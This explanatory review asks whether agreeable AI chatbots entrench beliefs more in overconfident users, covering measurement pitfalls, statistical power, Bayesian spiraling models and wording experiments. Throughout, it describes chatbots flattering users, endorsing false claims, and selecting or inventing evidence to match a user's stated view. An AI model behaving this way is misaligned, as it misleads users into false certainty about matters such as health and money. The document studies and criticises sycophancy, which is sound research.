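# Overconfident users and belief entrenchment by agreeable AI

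## What would count as greater vulnerability

AI chatbots often agree with users even when the users are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In several recent experiments, people became more confident in their existing views after talking with an agreeable chatbot. This effect may be strongest in people who were overconfident to begin with, but that is hard to test, mainly because "overconfident" and "vulnerable" can each mean several things.

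Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, both believe that antibiotics cure flu, which is false because flu is caused by a virus and antibiotics act on bacteria. Ana is 60% confident and Ben is 95% confident. Each tells a chatbot, which agrees, and Ana's confidence rises to 80% and Ben's to 99%. Either could be considered the more vulnerable user, Ana because her confidence rose by 20 points and his by only 4, or Ben because he ended up more confident. His confidence in this one belief also doesn't show that he is an overconfident person in general.

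### Agreement and entrenchment

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the evidence or the user's interests warrant. A chatbot that agrees with a user who is right is not being sycophantic. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, call sycophancy informational when the model endorses a false factual claim, as in Ana's and Ben's case, cognitive when it endorses the user's interpretations or judgments, and affective when it reinforces the user's emotional state.

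For factual claims, researchers can count how often the model endorses a false one. A quarrel between two sisters has no correct answer to check against, so someone has to judge the conversation itself. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) introduces an eight-item questionnaire for doing this. A rater reads a conversation and scores each item from 1 to 5. Three items cover uncritical agreement (for instance, whether the chatbot questioned the user's assumptions, scored in reverse), three cover obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery, and two cover excitement. In two samples of just under 300 raters each, chatbots told to flatter averaged 4.09 and 3.94, compared with 2.70 and 2.92 for chatbots told to challenge the user. Excitement contributed little to the gap.

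The raters were onlookers, though. Someone whose own opinion is being discussed may see good sense in a reply that an onlooker would call flattery, as Rehani and colleagues acknowledge. They also had AI models apply the scale to 838 conversations, and the models gave the flattering chatbots averages between 4.73 and 4.91 out of 5. That leaves almost no room to distinguish a rather sycophantic chatbot from an extremely sycophantic one. (The paper is inconsistent about which models did the rating. Its methods section lists GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while its discussion lists GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.5.) A study of vulnerability needs some measure of this kind for every conversation, because a chatbot that agreed more with Ben than with Ana would have exposed Ben to more sycophancy.

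Belief entrenchment, which an AI's agreement may cause, means that a belief becomes more certain, more extreme or harder to correct even though the evidence for it has not improved. Researchers usually ask people to rate their beliefs before and after the chat. Attitude certainty is how sure a person is of a view, and attitude extremity is how far the view lies from the midpoint of the scale. A person can hold an extreme view tentatively or be completely sure of a moderate one. To test whether a belief has become harder to correct, a researcher has to offer a correction and measure how much the belief weakens. If people who lean in opposite directions both become more extreme after using AI, their views end up further apart, which is called divergence. Convergence means that their views end up closer together.

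### Overconfidence, need for closure and expertise

Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds accuracy. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), showed that psychologists had used the word for three different things. Overestimation is thinking one performed better than one did, as when a student believes she got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking one is better than others. Overprecision is being too sure that one's answer is right. Researchers usually test for overprecision by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some number, such as the length of the Nile. Fewer than half of these ranges contain the correct number.

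Scoring overplacement takes some care, because some people really are better than others. Moore and Healy subtract the real difference from the believed one:

overplacement = (own expected score − other's expected score) − (own actual score − other's actual score)

Overestimation of one's own score and overplacement relative to others tend to move in opposite directions. Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 ten-question quizzes each. On the hard quizzes, the students averaged 0.71 correct answers but believed they had 1.50. On the easy ones, they averaged 8.86 and believed they had 8.64. The students therefore overestimated their scores on the hard quizzes, but also wrongly thought they had done worse than others on them. This happens because people have imperfect information about their own performance and even less about others', so they rely on their prior expectations. Suppose a student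 expected scores around 5, but she and everyone else got 1. She might guess 2 for herself and 3 for the others. She has overestimated her score by one point, but her overplacement score is (2 − 3) − (1 − 1) = −1. A researcher who uses a hard quiz to find overconfident users may therefore pick out different people from one who asks users to rank themselves.

Researchers also disagree about whether overconfidence is a stable trait. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, had 381 baseball fans forecast games, solve visual puzzles and guess strangers' weights. Overestimation on one task barely predicted overestimation on another, with an average correlation of 0.12. Overprecision was much more consistent across tasks, at 0.68, but in a separate sample, answers to different kinds of questions about certainty correlated at only about 0.11. Lawson, Larrick and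 Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, reached the opposite conclusion. They analyzed many measures together, as personality researchers do, and found a stable common core across all three forms of overconfidence. Both results can be true, because a weak signal in each task adds up across many tasks. A short quiz on one subject is therefore a poor way for chatbot studies to identify overconfident people, unless it covers the subject of the chat.

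Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, tried to avoid this problem by measuring overconfidence with a task on which skill hardly helps. People see heavily blurred pictures for a quarter of a second, guess what each one shows, and then estimate their score. Li and colleagues gave the task to 138 people, who on average scored 5.6 out of ten, close to chance, but thought they had scored 2.4. Although participants were underconfident on average, the task could still rank them correctly by overconfidence, and the ranking is what matters for identifying who is affected most.

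Need for closure is a stable preference for a definite answer over continued uncertainty. Theorists link it to seizing on an early answer and freezing on it. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire about such things as disliking uncertain situations. Need for closure is distinct from overconfidence. In a sample of 163 basketball fans, Li and colleagues found that none of the traits they measured, including need for closure, was consistently related to people's certainty about a forecast.

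Expertise is knowledge or skill in the subject at hand. A researcher can test it, infer it from someone's training or job, or ask them about it. Asking is the easiest method but the worst for studying overconfidence, because people who overrate their knowledge will also report more expertise.

### Three claims and one coefficient

Writers on the subject often confuse three claims, any of which can be true without the others. The first is that agreeable AI makes people overconfident, which treats overconfidence as an outcome. Steve Rathje and colleagues concluded this from experiments with GPT-4o in 2025. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) summarises those experiments. Du and colleagues predict the same outcome on theoretical grounds for people who hear a lot of uncritical praise. The second claim is that overconfident people hold firmer beliefs whatever the chatbot does,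 which statisticians call a main effect of overconfidence. The third claim is that agreeable AI affects overconfident people more than it affects others. That would make overconfidence a moderator, a trait or condition that changes the size of an effect.

A regression keeps them apart:

belief change = b0 + b1·agreeable AI + b2·overconfidence + b3·(agreeable AI × overconfidence)

For simplicity, let agreeable AI be 1 for people who got the agreeable chatbot and 0 for people who got the comparison, and let overconfidence be 1 for overconfident people and 0 for everyone else. The following example uses invented numbers.

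| Average rise in confidence (points) | Comparison chatbot | Agreeable chatbot | Effect of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other users | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Overconfident users | 3 | 8 | 5 |

Here b0 is 1, the drift among ordinary users with the comparison chatbot. The effect of agreement on those users, b1, is 3. Overconfident users drift 2 points further even with the comparison chatbot, so b2 is 2. Agreement adds 5 points for them and 3 for the others, so b3 is also 2. Only b3 measures whether overconfident users are more vulnerable to agreement. If researchers gave everybody the agreeable chatbot, they would see rises of 8 among overconfident users and 4 among the others, and might report that overconfidence doubles the damage, when half of that gap has nothing to do with agreement. If they also analyzed final confidence instead of change, b2 would include the higher confidence that people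 like Ben started with.

How to interpret b3 also depends on which condition is coded 0. That condition may be a baseline chatbot with no instruction to be more or less agreeable, a chatbot instructed to argue, or no chatbot at all. If the comparison is with an argumentative chatbot, a large b3 could mean only that overconfident people become less, or more, entrenched in their beliefs when something contradicts them.

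Even a well-estimated b3 cannot establish that overconfidence itself makes users more vulnerable, because researchers can randomly assign the agreeable chatbot but not overconfidence. If overconfident users' beliefs shift more, the reason may be something correlated with overconfidence, such as knowing less about the subject. To compare overconfidence with need for closure and expertise, a study has to put all three into the same regression, each multiplied by agreeable AI and each on a comparable scale. It also has to measure overconfidence before the chat. Otherwise, researchers will mistake any overconfidence the chatbot produced for a trait the user already had.

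### Four measurement problems

Ceilings affect nearly every study of confident people. Ben started at 95% and could rise by at most 5 points, while Ana could rise by 40. On a seven-point scale, someone who starts at 7 cannot rise at all. Confident users will therefore tend to look resistant to agreement when change is measured in points, even if they are not. Measured in odds, Ana rose from 3:2 to 4:1, a factor of about 2.7, and Ben rose from 19:1 to 99:1, a factor of about 5.2. The same four answers make Ana the more affected user in points and Ben the more affected user in odds, so b3 can change sign with the choice of scale. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data.

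Regression to the mean pushes results in the same direction as the ceiling. Any single rating is partly chance, so Ben may have said 95% when he would usually say 90%. If researchers pick people for a high first rating, their second rating will on average be lower, with or without a chatbot, and people with low first ratings will tend to rise. In a before-and-after study without a comparison group, it will look as if AI lowers the confidence of people who started high and raises it in people who started low. A randomized comparison group largely solves this, because the same drift occurs in both groups and subtracting one group's average change from the other's removes it.

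The overconfidence score has a related distortion that subtracting does not correct. People's estimates of their own scores lean towards what they expected to score, so low scorers tend to overestimate and high scorers to underestimate. An "overconfident" group may therefore consist largely of people who did badly on the quiz.

Many studies use confidence as a stand-in for overconfidence without scoring accuracy. This risks misclassifying people like Ben. If 19 out of 20 of the beliefs he holds with 95% confidence are true, he is perfectly calibrated and happened to be wrong about antibiotics. Confidence also carries some information about knowledge. In *Thinking without knowing*, a study of blackjack strategy, 118 people were on average 80.1% confident and 62.0% correct, and confidence correlated with knowledge at 0.30. In *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, which used puzzles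 with a tempting wrong answer, people who fell for that answer were very confident, but people who got the puzzle right were even more confident. Selecting the most confident participants in that study would therefore have included many who were right.

When overconfidence is scored as confidence minus accuracy, someone who is 80% confident and 60% correct gets the same score, 20 points, as someone who is 60% confident and 40% correct. If agreement moves the less knowledgeable person more, a regression on this score can attribute the effect of ignorance to overconfidence. The alternative is to test what confidence predicts among people of equal accuracy, which Parker and Stone (2010), in *Identifying the Effects of Unjustified Confidence versus Overconfidence*, call unjustified confidence. Their simulations show that the two methods can lead to different conclusions, so a study that reports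 only one leaves open whether confidence or lack of knowledge explains the effect.

Then there is statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that is really there. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, works through the arithmetic. Take N people, half with the agreeable chatbot and half with the comparison, and let σ be the spread of individual results. The average effect of agreement is a difference between two groups of N/2, and its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

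√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

Now split the sample evenly into overconfident and other users. The interaction is a difference between two differences and rests on four groups of N/4, so its standard error is

√(4 · σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The interaction's standard error is twice that of the average effect. In the invented table above, the interaction is also half as large, at 2 points rather than 4, so its ratio of effect to error is a quarter as large. Standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so making up the difference takes 4² = 16 times as many people. If 300 participants are enough to detect the average effect, detecting the interaction takes 4,800.

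With the original sample of 300, a study that has an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. When it detects one, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large. So a small study's failure to find moderation is very weak evidence that there is none, and any striking moderation it finds is probably exaggerated.

The factor of 16 depends on the assumed pattern of effects. If agreement moved overconfident users by 30 points and others by 10, four times the sample would be enough. If it did not move the others at all, the original sample would be enough. Ordinary experiments can therefore detect extreme differences in vulnerability, but they will usually miss moderate ones.

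Data Colada, a blog on research methods, describes how underpowered studies still report interactions. Some researchers find a significant effect in one group but not in the other and call that moderation, although the two effects may hardly differ. Others split a continuous score at the median after seeing the results. A researcher with a list of overconfidence scores could easily do either.

### Four meanings of "vulnerable"

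Even if the study avoids all of these problems, it needs a definition of the most vulnerable user, and how Ana and Ben compare depends on that definition.

If vulnerability means the largest change in belief, Ana is more vulnerable, at least on the percentage scale, where her confidence changed by 20 points and Ben's by 4. Ben is more vulnerable if it means the firmest final belief, but he was nearly that certain before he used the chatbot. A measure of the AI's effect on him should exclude the certainty he already had.

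Measuring resistance to correction requires a third rating, taken after someone disputes the belief. Suppose a pharmacist now tells both of them that antibiotics do nothing against flu, and Ana drops from 80% to 45% while Ben drops from 99% to 98%. Ben resisted the correction more on any scale. The only way to find out whether the chatbot caused this is to give the same correction to comparable people who never heard the chatbot agree. A study that stops at the second rating cannot detect this kind of harm, and it could miss someone whose rating stayed the same while the belief became harder to correct.

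Consequences depend on what people do with a belief. If Ana and Ben would each ask a doctor for antibiotics once they were more than 70% sure, then the chatbot's agreement changed the behavior of only Ana, the less confident user, by raising her above 70%. Ben would have asked anyway. The stakes also differ between people, and confidence ratings don't measure them. Du and colleagues imagine a user who plans to put all of his retirement savings into a single cryptocurrency and hears from a chatbot that the idea is great, especially given his expertise in finance. A rise of two or three points in his confidence could be enough to settle that decision, yet he would rank near the bottom if users were sorted by how much their confidence changed.

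## What theories of belief updating predict for confident users

Agreement might affect an overconfident user more than other people, less, or to the same degree, and each prediction follows from different assumptions about how people learn. Most formal models of the problem start from Bayes' rule, the standard account of how a rational person revises a belief. Written in odds, the rule is a multiplication:

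new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. To update, a person multiplies her odds by this ratio, so evidence with a ratio of 3 turns odds of 1:1 into 3:1. She can apply this rule perfectly and still reach a wrong conclusion if she misjudges where the evidence comes from, which is easy to do with an agreeable chatbot.

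### Evidence that follows the user's guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) work out what happens to a perfectly rational user who makes this mistake. Evidence she has already seen, d0, gives her a degree of belief p(h | d0) in each hypothesis h. She then tells the chatbot one hypothesis, h\*. They assume that she picks it in proportion to her beliefs, so someone who is 60% sure that antibiotics cure flu states that view 60% of the time and the opposite view 40% of the time.

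An unbiased chatbot ignores h\* and replies with evidence d1 from the true process, meaning whatever the world really produces. The user updates:

p(h | d0, d1) ∝ p(d1 | h) · p(h | d0)

After n such replies, the logarithm of her belief in h is, apart from a constant,

log p(h | d0) + log p(d1 | h) + … + log p(dn | h).

A user's starting belief contributes one fixed term, while the evidence contributes a new term with every reply. The evidence therefore eventually outweighs the starting belief, and if one of her hypotheses is correct, her belief in it approaches 100%. This also happens if she starts out confident and wrong, but it takes longer.

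A sycophantic chatbot instead draws d1 from p(d | h\*), the evidence one would expect if the user's stated hypothesis were true. She doesn't know this, so she treats d1 as independent evidence and updates as before. Her average belief in h, across all the hypotheses she might state and all the replies she might get, is

Σ over d1 of [ p(d1 | h) p(h | d0) / Σ over h′ of p(d1 | h′) p(h′ | d0) ] × [ Σ over h\* of p(d1 | h\*) p(h\* | d0) ].

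The last bracket is the same sum as the denominator, so the two cancel. This leaves p(h | d0) multiplied by the total probability of all possible replies, which is 1, so on average her belief is the same after the reply as before it.

Suppose 100 people are each 60% sure that antibiotics cure flu, and that supporting evidence turns up 75% of the time if this is true and 25% of the time if it is false. Sixty of them tell an agreeable chatbot that antibiotics work, and 40 say that they don't. The chatbot selects evidence as if each person were right, so 45 of the 60 and 10 of the 40 get evidence that antibiotics work. If everyone treats the evidence as unbiased, those 55 people become 82% sure, the other 45 fall to 33%, and the average stays at 60%. Because antibiotics don't cure flu, an honest chatbot would have given contrary evidence to 75 of the 100, and the average would have fallen to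 45%.

Individuals do change, however. A user who keeps stating the same h\* keeps getting evidence that fits it, so her belief in h\* approaches 100%, just as an honest chatbot would have led her to the truth. She picked h\* on the strength of d0 alone, and nothing she has heard since bears on whether it is correct. Batista and Griffiths stress that she needs no confirmation bias for this to happen. In their model, agreement makes well-calibrated people overconfident, and overconfidence as a prior trait plays no part. (Their experiment with GPT-5.1 found the predicted rise in confidence on a number puzzle.)

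The average change in belief is zero only if people voice their doubts as often as they feel them. Someone who leans 60% towards a view will probably just state it. If all 100 people say that antibiotics work, 75 get supporting evidence and the group's average confidence in this false claim rises to 70%.

### The same evidence at 50% and at 90%

Cara and Dev each get one reply from a chatbot agreeing with a false claim. Cara starts out 50% confident in the claim and Dev 90%, and both treat the chatbot's agreement as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.

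| | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 50% (1:1) | 90% (9:1) |
| After agreement | 75% (3:1) | 96.4% (27:1) |
| Rise in percentage points | 25 | 6.4 |
| Rise in log-odds | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Contrary evidence needed to return to 50% | 3 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
| After agreement, then a 9-to-1 correction | 25% | 75% |
| After the same correction with no chat | 10% | 50% |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by 3 always adds about 1.10 to the log-odds. By that measure the chatbot affected Cara and Dev equally, although Cara's belief changed more in percentage points and Dev's ended up firmer.

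The chatbot's agreement also made both users harder to correct, tripling the strength of evidence needed to bring each back to 50%. Dev needed 9-to-1 evidence before the chat and needs 27-to-1 evidence now. If researchers gave both users a 9-to-1 correction and compared them with similar people who never chatted, the chatbot would appear to have added 15 percentage points to Cara's final belief and 25 to Dev's. Measured this way, Cara looks more affected before the correction and Dev more affected after it, although both gave the chatbot's reply the same weight.

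The reply changes only what Cara does if people act on a belief once they are 70% confident in it, and only what Dev does if they wait until they are 95% confident, as they might before an irreversible decision.

Suppose the evidence available to both Cara and Dev justifies only 50% confidence, so Dev's 90% is overconfident. The chatbot's agreement carries no information about the claim, so 50% is still justified afterwards. Cara's excess confidence goes from 0 to 25 points and Dev's from 40 to 46. Simple Bayesian updating therefore adds more overconfidence to Cara, who started with none. It also predicts equal shifts in log-odds, which researchers can use as a null hypothesis. Only a departure from equal shifts would show that confident users respond differently to agreement, rather than just starting at a different level of confidence.

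### When agreement feeds on itself

Real conversations last many rounds, and what the user says in one affects what the chatbot says in the next. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They use "delusional spiraling" to mean that a user grows more confident in a false belief over a long conversation.

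The user considers two possibilities, such as vaccines being safe or dangerous. In each round she states one of them, choosing in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot privately samples two pieces of data and reports one, and the user updates by Bayes' rule. With probability π, the chatbot replies sycophantically, reporting whatever most supports the opinion she has just stated and inventing data if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two data points at random and reports it truthfully. The user assumes the chatbot always replies in this second way. As a rough guide to real chatbots, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark that put π between 50% and 70% for several leading models.

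The simulation covered 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. The user always started at 50% confidence, and the outcome measured was how often she became at least 99% confident in the falsehood. With a truthful chatbot, this almost never happened. It was significantly more common with π at 10%, and with π at 100% it happened in half of the conversations. In the other half, the user became just as certain of the truth, because a fully sycophantic chatbot amplifies whichever way she happens to lean early on. A chatbot that invented data at random, without regard to her opinion, led her to false certainty less often than the sycophantic one at every level of π above zero.

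Each report in these simulations has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so a user who starts at 50% confidence needs 12 more supporting than opposing reports to reach 99%. A user who starts at 90% needs 6. The same settings imply the following chances of reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues report the figure for a user who starts at 50% and talks to the fully sycophantic chatbot, and the other figures come from applying their rules by hand.

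| Initial confidence in the falsehood | Truthful chatbot | Fully sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | under 1% | 50% |
| 60% | about 1% | 74% |
| 90% | about 9% | over 99% |

Here sycophancy does the most harm to the user who starts out confident, even though all users give each report the same weight and the chatbot applies the same rule to all of them. This is partly because the confident user starts closer to certainty. She also gets more support for the false belief, since a user at 90% voices it in nine rounds out of ten and is supported each time, whereas a user at 50% voices the opposite belief in half the rounds. Cara's and Dev's case leaves out this feedback because it uses a single scripted reply. The table shows the effect of confidence in a false belief. Someone who starts out 90% confident in the truth would almost always end up certain of it.

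Chandra and colleagues then restrict the chatbot to reporting true data, though it can still choose which data to report. Spirals become rarer but still increase with π. They also model an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how sycophantic, and who estimates π and the truth together as the conversation proceeds. Her risk is much lower than the naive user's, but it remains significantly above the level for a truthful chatbot when π is between 10% and 50%. From 60% upwards the risk falls, because she easily notices such constant agreement and stops learning from it. For an informed user, a chatbot that selects true facts is more dangerous than one that makes things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

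A user could be overconfident about vaccines and still be quite suspicious of chatbots, so researchers need to measure overconfidence and naivety about sycophancy separately. The two overlap only when a user is too sure that the chatbot is impartial, which is overprecision about the chatbot rather than the topic being discussed.

A model borrowed from physics gives a different prediction for confident users. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, let a user's log-odds, H, change continuously under two forces. One is the user's tendency to drift back towards a stable view. The other is sycophantic feedback, aH, where a is the strength of the chatbot's echoing multiplied by the user's liking for flattery. For a user with no natural tilt either way, and with one convenient choice of constants,

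dH/dt = aH − sinh(H).

If a is below 1, any initial leaning fades. If a is above 1, the leaning grows until the forces balance. With a at 2, they balance at about 90% confidence, so users who start at 55% or 85% both rise to that level, and someone who starts at 97% drifts down to it. Initial confidence then determines the direction of the final belief but not its strength, and the least confident users change the most. Strong outside evidence can still reverse the belief, although more feedback makes this harder. Ghosh and colleagues did not fit the model to data, but it shows that feedback need not harm the most confident users most. Whether it does depends on what, if anything, pulls a belief back.

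### Users who discount agreement

If people know that chatbots agree too much, they can allow for it, as one allows for a friend who praises everything. In an appendix to the October 2026 version of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) model users who do this. Two people each choose a number that should be as close as possible to an unknown quantity θ. One expects θ to be around μ_up and the other expects it to be around μ_down, and both are uncertain to the same degree, with variance σu². The AI observes θ with some error, of variance σa², and calls the result s. It trades accuracy off against agreement, so its message is

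m = s + βd,

where β is its level of sycophancy and d is +1 for the person leaning up and −1 for the person leaning down. The users don't know β exactly, but they know its average, β̄, and its variance, σβ². A rational user subtracts the flattery she expects and averages what is left with her own view:

choice = (1 − w)μ + w(m − β̄d), with w = σu² / (σu² + σa² + σβ²).

The gap between the two people's choices then changes by

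w × [2(β − β̄) − (μ_up − μ_down)].

Suppose the two people start at +10 and −10, the AI's own estimate is 0, β is 6 and w is one half. The AI tells one person +6 and the other −6. If both expect sycophancy of 6, they infer that the AI's estimate is 0 and choose +5 and −5, so the gap shrinks from 20 to 10 even though the AI flattered both of them. If they naively expect no sycophancy, they take the messages literally and choose +8 and −8. They still converge, but the AI has misled them, and the gap shrinks only to 16. They diverge only if sycophancy exceeds what they expect by more than half the initial gap (10 in this example). People who know how sycophantic chatbots are on average can still be misled by one that is more sycophantic than usual. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that less frequent AI users converged less in their experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, as the model predicts if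 those users are more naive.

Overprecision fits naturally into this model, although overconfidence isn't part of it. An overprecise user behaves as if σu² were smaller than it should be, which lowers w. If the two error terms add up to 100, a user with σu² of 100 gives the advice a weight of one half, while a user who behaves as if σu² were 25 gives it a weight of one fifth. Each extra unit of unexpected sycophancy widens the gap between ordinary users by 1 unit, but between overprecise users by only 0.4. Overprecise users are thus less susceptible to sycophancy, but they also learn less from the advice. If the AI's estimate is 0 and everyone discounts correctly, their gap shrinks by 4 instead of 10. Researchers who compared only the final gaps might conclude that sycophancy had entrenched these users, when the gap remained wide because they gave the advice little weight.

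These results seem to conflict with those of Batista and Griffiths because the two models make different assumptions about what a reply contains. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, every message contains the AI's honest estimate plus a shift, so a user who subtracts the shift gets real information. In Batista and Griffiths' model, the reply depends only on what the user said, so a user who accounts for this learns nothing new and can do no better than keep her original belief. Real replies presumably fall somewhere in between. They are probably closer to Conlon and Schwardmann's assumption for questions with well-documented answers than for a user's private theory about a colleague.

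### How overconfidence could raise or lower susceptibility

Overconfident users might get more agreement even from a chatbot that treats everyone alike, because they state their view more consistently, as the 90% user does in Chandra and colleagues' model. The difference in agreement would be larger if firm wording also makes chatbots more compliant.

Confident users might also discount a chatbot's agreement less than other users do. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) summarizes a 2025 result by Gentzkow and colleagues that people who judge a source by whether it agrees with their own reasoning come to overtrust like-minded sources if that reasoning is even slightly biased. The more someone overrates her own reasoning, the more credit she may give a chatbot for agreeing with it.

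Confidence may change how people weigh evidence in general. *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition* (Rollwage and Fleming, 2021) simulates a person who multiplies the log-odds of evidence by 1 + b(2c − 1) if it confirms her view and by 1 − b(2c − 1) if it contradicts it, where c is her confidence and b is the strength of the bias. At 50% confidence she is unbiased. At 90% confidence, with b at 0.5, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises her confidence to 97.7% if it agrees with her, compared with 96.4% for a Bayesian. If it contradicts her, her confidence falls to 82%, compared with 75% for a Bayesian. In the simulations, this bias did no harm overall when confidence tracked accuracy well, and it helped when confidence tracked accuracy very well. It did harm when confidence tracked accuracy poorly. Poor tracking is related to overconfidence but not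 identical to it, since someone can be too confident on average and still be more confident when she is right than when she is wrong.

There is some laboratory evidence for the habit. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) had people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, rate their confidence, and then see a second, equally truthful display before deciding again. In one experiment with 28 people, the researchers altered the first display in a way that raised average confidence without changing accuracy. The more this raised a person's confidence, the more it reduced how often they changed their mind. Brain recordings from 25 other people suggested that after a confident decision, people processed confirming motion more strongly and largely ignored contrary motion. The analysis allowed for confident people simply starting nearer to a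 decision, as Dev does, and also found unequal weighting. But in *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025) reanalyzed nine datasets with 176 people who judged the average color of eight shapes, and found that evidence against a choice had too much influence on confidence. They studied how people form confidence in the first place rather than how they react to later evidence, so both results can be true. Neither study involved a chatbot, and judging moving dots is very different from forming political opinions.

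Overconfident users might check what they hear less often. People in general tend to look for evidence that fits their beliefs, and *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* describes earlier research that found this in media choices and simple laboratory tasks. Cheng and Reshidi model how a company that wants its chatbot to look reliable could benefit from this tendency. When users check every answer equally often, the company does best if the chatbot exaggerates, moving its answers away from what users already believe. When users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, some sycophancy becomes the best policy, because agreeable answers are checked less. The model takes users' checking habits as given. It is plausible that overconfident users check agreeable answers even less than others do, but this is a further assumption.

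There are also two reasons an agreeable AI might affect confident users less. A user who is already 95% sure can become only slightly more confident, at least in percentage points. And people who are very sure of themselves may pay little attention to any adviser, including a chatbot, as the low weight w implies. Overplacement could either weaken or strengthen the chatbot's influence. Someone who wrongly thinks she knows more than the chatbot may ignore it, while someone who wrongly thinks she is better than other people at spotting flattery may see no need to discount what it says.

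An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving everyone the same scripted replies, some agreeing and some contradicting, and measuring the change in log-odds.

| If overconfident users… | Scripted agreement moves them… | Scripted contradiction moves them… | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| draw more agreement | as much as others | as much as others | A difference appears only in free conversation |
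| discount agreement less | more than others | as much as others, or less | The difference persists after a warning about sycophancy |
| seek fewer tests | as much as others at first | as much as others at first | A difference appears once users can check the answers |
| have little room to move | as much as others | as much as others | They move less in percentage points after agreement |
| pay little attention to advisers | less than others | less than others | The same happens with human advisers |

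A user who ignores everyone and one who gives extra weight to whatever supports her both barely change their beliefs when contradicted. Agreement distinguishes them, because only the second becomes more confident, but that increase is hard to measure when her confidence is already near 100%. On a scale of whole percentages, a rise from 99% to 99.7% registers as one point, although it triples the odds. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing claims about which overconfident people are only moderately sure, or by presenting a correction after the agreement to bring beliefs back to a range where differences are visible.

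Several of these processes could also operate in the same person. For example, an overconfident user may draw twice as much agreement from the AI as other users do but give each agreeing reply half the weight. An experiment with free conversation would then find that overconfidence makes no difference to the AI's effect on belief. The same user would look resistant in an experiment with scripted replies, which holds the amount of agreement fixed, and more exposed in a count of agreeing replies, which ignores the weight she gives them.

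## Whether AI models agree more with confident users

If chatbots agree more with overconfident users, those users are exposed to more sycophancy, even if they react to each agreeing reply like everyone else. Researchers can test part of this without human participants by sending a model the same claim in hesitant and confident wording and comparing the replies. These tests don't measure anyone's beliefs or show who writes confidently.

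### Asking, believing and being convinced

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is the most direct test. The researchers started with 40 yes/no questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that…") and a conviction ("I am convinced that…"). The beliefs and convictions were in both the first person and the third ("the user believes…"), and every assertion had an affirmative and a negative version, which made ten assertions per question. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 questions and assertions ten times each. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the replies from 0 to 15 for excessive agreement, flattery and similar behavior.

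Replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher than replies to questions, which scored close to zero. The type of assertion mattered much less. Dubois and colleagues report these effects as log-odds, which convert to the following odds ratios.

| Change in wording | Odds of a more sycophantic score multiply by about |
|---|---|
| From a question to an assertion | 34 |
| From a plain statement to a belief | 2.4 |
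| From a belief to a conviction | 1.1 |
| From "the user" to "I" | 1.2 |

The UK AI Security Institute concludes in its own summary of the study that models agree more with users who seem more committed to their position. The evidence that certainty itself matters is weaker than this suggests. "I believe al dente pasta is better" is, if anything, less certain than "Al dente pasta is better", so the step from statement to belief may not increase certainty. Adding "I believe" does tell the model that a particular person holds the view. The step from belief to conviction is the clearest increase in certainty, but it has the smallest effect in the table. Asserting a view instead of asking about it accounted for most of the sycophancy, and a person who is quite unsure can do that too.

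The choice of chatbot also affected sycophancy more than how sure the user sounded did. The odds of a higher sycophancy score were almost five times as high for GPT-4o as for GPT-5. Sycophancy was generally mild, with a median score of 1. Having a model reword assertions as questions before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

### Confident claims about facts

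Those 40 questions had no correct answers. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) used about 42,000 questions that each had a correct answer of a word or a short phrase. They gave 14 open-weight models (models anyone can download) each question alone, and then with a right or wrong answer suggested in 21 different wordings. Wrong suggestions made the models abandon about a fifth of the answers they got right without a suggestion.

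"I am not very sure that the answer is X" was the least persuasive wording, whether X was right or wrong. Stated confidence was one of the three features of wording that mattered most, although it mattered less when X was wrong. The most harmful wording was "We think the answer is X", which cut accuracy from 57% to 28% when X was wrong. No other wording, including "I am very sure", cut it by more than 16 points. Claiming expertise had almost the same effect as denying it. If these results hold for chatbots generally, users who are too sure of an answer (overprecision) will get more agreement than users who only overrate their standing (overplacement).

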